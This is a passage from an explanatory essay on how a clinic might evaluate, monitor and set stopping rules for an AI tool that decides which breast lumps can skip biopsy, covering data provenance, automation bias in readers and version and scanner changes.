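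Some models give two outputs that can also be checked against each other. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBUS, a model that gives both a BI-RADS grade and a probability of cancer. If the two conflict, a doctor can review the case. The check is fairly weak because the model's top-ranked grade was correct only 28.5% of the time on average, although most of the wrong grades were close to the correct one. Both outputs also come from the same network, so a cancer that resembles a benign lesion could get a low value for both.

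Design evidence works best for mistakes that someone can define in advance, such as a wrong side or a missing view. No rule can catch every cancer that looks like a harmless cyst, so the clinic still needs the large test to check for missed cancers.

### Where data provenance enters the case

The table shows which parts of the case depend on data provenance, and what the clinic could do if Alder's developer had published nothing.

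| Question | Answer from Alder's record | Can local testing fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tested patients resemble the clinic's? | Consecutive lumps, 10% of them cancers | Yes, by testing the clinic's own consecutive patients |
| Was the test independent? | Yes: two new hospitals, and scans made after the training scans | It cannot settle this for the developer's test, but new local scans can replace that test |
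| Which groups were absent? | Men and breasts with implants are outside the intended use; ethnicity is unknown at one hospital | Only for groups with enough cancers at the clinic |
| Did the model learn a shortcut? | The developer erased calipers and tested for their effect | Only for shortcuts that the testers think of |
| Were the training labels right? | Biopsy or two years of follow-up | No, although a local test would reveal some of the resulting mistakes |
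| Does the result cover a new scanner? | Only 16 cancers came from Philips machines | Yes, after collecting enough cancers on that scanner |
| Does it cover a new version? | No, only the weights with the listed fingerprint | Yes, if the clinic knows that the version has changed |

Local testing fills a gap in the evidence only if the testers record the relevant facts. The Leeds dataset contained no demographic information except age, so Sharma and colleagues could not describe the ethnic mix of the women they tested. A hospital therefore could not tell from the study whether its own population had a similar mix.

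Different changes affect different parts of the safety case. A new scanner undermines the claims about missed cancers and poor images, since Kumar and Blaivas report that accuracy often falls on another manufacturer's machine. The wrong-side claim still holds if the new scanner records the side in the same way. A new model version undermines every claim that rests on the model's answers, including claims about how the doctor responds to them, but doesn't affect the outside checks. Writing down in advance which claims each change affects lets the clinic work out what to retest after a change.

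Patient groups missing from the data are the hardest gap to fill locally. A clinic that sees three cancers a year in women from one ethnic group would need a century to collect 300 cases. A developer with scans from many countries might already know how well the model works for that group, and could publish the result as one row in a table.

### Whether readers catch the software's mistakes

If the doctor's opinion is independent of Alder's, both would clear an estimated 1.8% of cancers. If half of the doctors who would have ordered a biopsy change their minds when Alder wrongly clears a cancer, that share rises to 5.7%.

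There is little direct evidence from ultrasound. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 medical students and doctors in Copenhagen scanned the same five patients, first without help and then with the S-Detect software. They changed their biopsy recommendation in 11 cases, 4 times from wrong to right and 7 times from right to wrong. Students made seven of the 11 changes. With so few changes, the difference between four and seven could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the software helped.

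The same study also suggests that the software's answer can depend on who holds the probe. S-Detect correctly diagnosed between two and five of the five patients, depending on the operator. It identified the only cancer in 15% of attempts. On one benign nodule it was right 55% of the time, so the diagnosis depended heavily on which frame the operator chose. The clinic's test of Alder should therefore use images taken by the staff who will use it, including the least experienced.

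People can also rely on software too little. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from single images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they could see a model's estimate, but the model's own error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better to follow it more closely. They relied on it appropriately in about two-thirds of cases, and two of the ten agreed with it every time.

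Nicolson and colleagues then showed the clinicians an explanation of each estimate. Confidence rose slightly, but accuracy did not improve significantly, and some clinicians did worse. An argument that doctors will notice Alder's mistakes because the system highlights part of the image would need better evidence. However, clinicians do not normally judge a fetus's age by eye, and may trust their own opinion more on a familiar task.

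The most worrying results come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Elnaeem adds that readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if it made a lesion look benign, which is the kind of mistake that matters for Alder.

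According to Elnaeem, nobody has yet done this experiment with sonographers during live scanning. They might do better, because they can move the probe and look again, or worse, because they are short of time. The clinic could run a small version on stored scans, with some false "no biopsy" answers mixed in, at no risk to patients.

The simplest safeguard is to make doctors record their own opinion before they see Alder's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. The clinic could go further and require a biopsy whenever the doctor first judged that the lump needed one. Alder's answer could then never reverse a doctor's decision to do a biopsy, although doctors who know that a second check is coming might still look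 less carefully.

### Monitoring and rules for stopping

Once women start to skip biopsies, the clinic loses its best source of information about mistakes. For a future trial of the Leeds rule, Sharma and colleagues propose scheduled follow-up and links to cancer registries to find missed cancers. The clinic could also offer biopsies to a random sample of the women the rule clears.

Meanwhile, the clinic can watch for signs that appear sooner. Alder cleared 73% of the lumps in its external test. If the clinic's patients are similar, it should clear about 146 of every 200, and the number would rarely fall below 127 or rise above 165 by chance. A result outside that range could mean a change in the patients, a new scanner setting or an unannounced update to Alder. The clinic should also track how many images Alder rejects and how often doctors overrule it.

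According to NSF, manufacturers following the new ISO guidance should have a monitoring plan where monitoring matters for safety. The plan should define what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version, and how often to check for drift, the gradual change in patients or equipment that can reduce accuracy. It should also give version numbers for the model and its training and test data. The guidance does not provide thresholds for detecting drift, so each manufacturer or hospital has to choose its own.

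For Alder, the stopping rules might look like this:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A report names the wrong breast | Stop at once, until someone finds the cause |
| The version changes, or answers change on a fixed set of 50 scans | Stop until the clinic has tested the new version |
| The clinic buys a new scanner | Do not use Alder with that scanner until it passes a local test |
| The share of lumps cleared moves outside the expected range | Return to normal biopsies while a doctor reviews recent cases |
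| Four or more missed cancers come to light in a year | Stop, and offer every woman whom the rule cleared another examination |

The last rule would often fail to detect a large rise in the miss rate. In a clinic with 100 eligible cancers a year and a true miss rate of 1%, four or more misses would occur in only about 2% of years, so false alarms would be rare. But if the miss rate tripled to 3%, the clinic would trigger the rule in only about 35% of years, even if every missed cancer came to light promptly. Counting missed cancers is therefore a last resort, and the other rules need to work without it.

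Stopping also takes preparation. The clinic needs a record of which women it cleared using each version of the model, or it cannot call the right people back. It also needs enough staff to resume the biopsies. If the developer hosts the model, the contract has to guarantee that the clinic can return to the previous version.

Someone also needs the authority to stop using the rule without asking permission from people who would lose money. Sharma and colleagues describe a possible payment scheme for Koios in which the supplier would receive 20% of the savings from avoided biopsies. This ties payment to results, but it gives the supplier and the hospital a financial reason to keep using the rule when the evidence starts to look doubtful.

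### Whether a good trial makes provenance secondary

Some people would consider most of this work on provenance unnecessary if a large randomised trial showed that patients did as well or better with the system. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. A system can also have a perfect provenance record and still help nobody. Nicolson and colleagues cite a similar argument that rigorous validation is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations.

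When a hospital is deciding which system to adopt, it should normally prefer a closed one with a strong trial to an open one with a full record but no trial, if the trial patients resemble its own. Leakage does not inflate the trial's result, because the patients are new to the model.

The comparison with drugs no longer holds after the trial, because a tablet's formula stays the same for decades, while developers update their models and hospitals replace their scanners. Repeating the trial after every change would be impossible. Even a trial large enough to show a difference in missed cancers may be too small to reveal rare failures.

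A developer could partly answer this objection by freezing the tested version. Provenance would then matter less, but the hospital would miss improvements and corrections, and the freeze would not help when a new scanner arrived.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same stored scans is more practical. If they disagree on 10 of 1,000, an expert can review those ten in an afternoon. The hospital can do this without the model's weights, but it needs to know which scans went into the update. A developer that hosts the model could have trained the new version on the hospital's earlier test scans. Unless the developer discloses what it used, the hospital cannot safely reuse its stored cancer scans and has to collect new ones.
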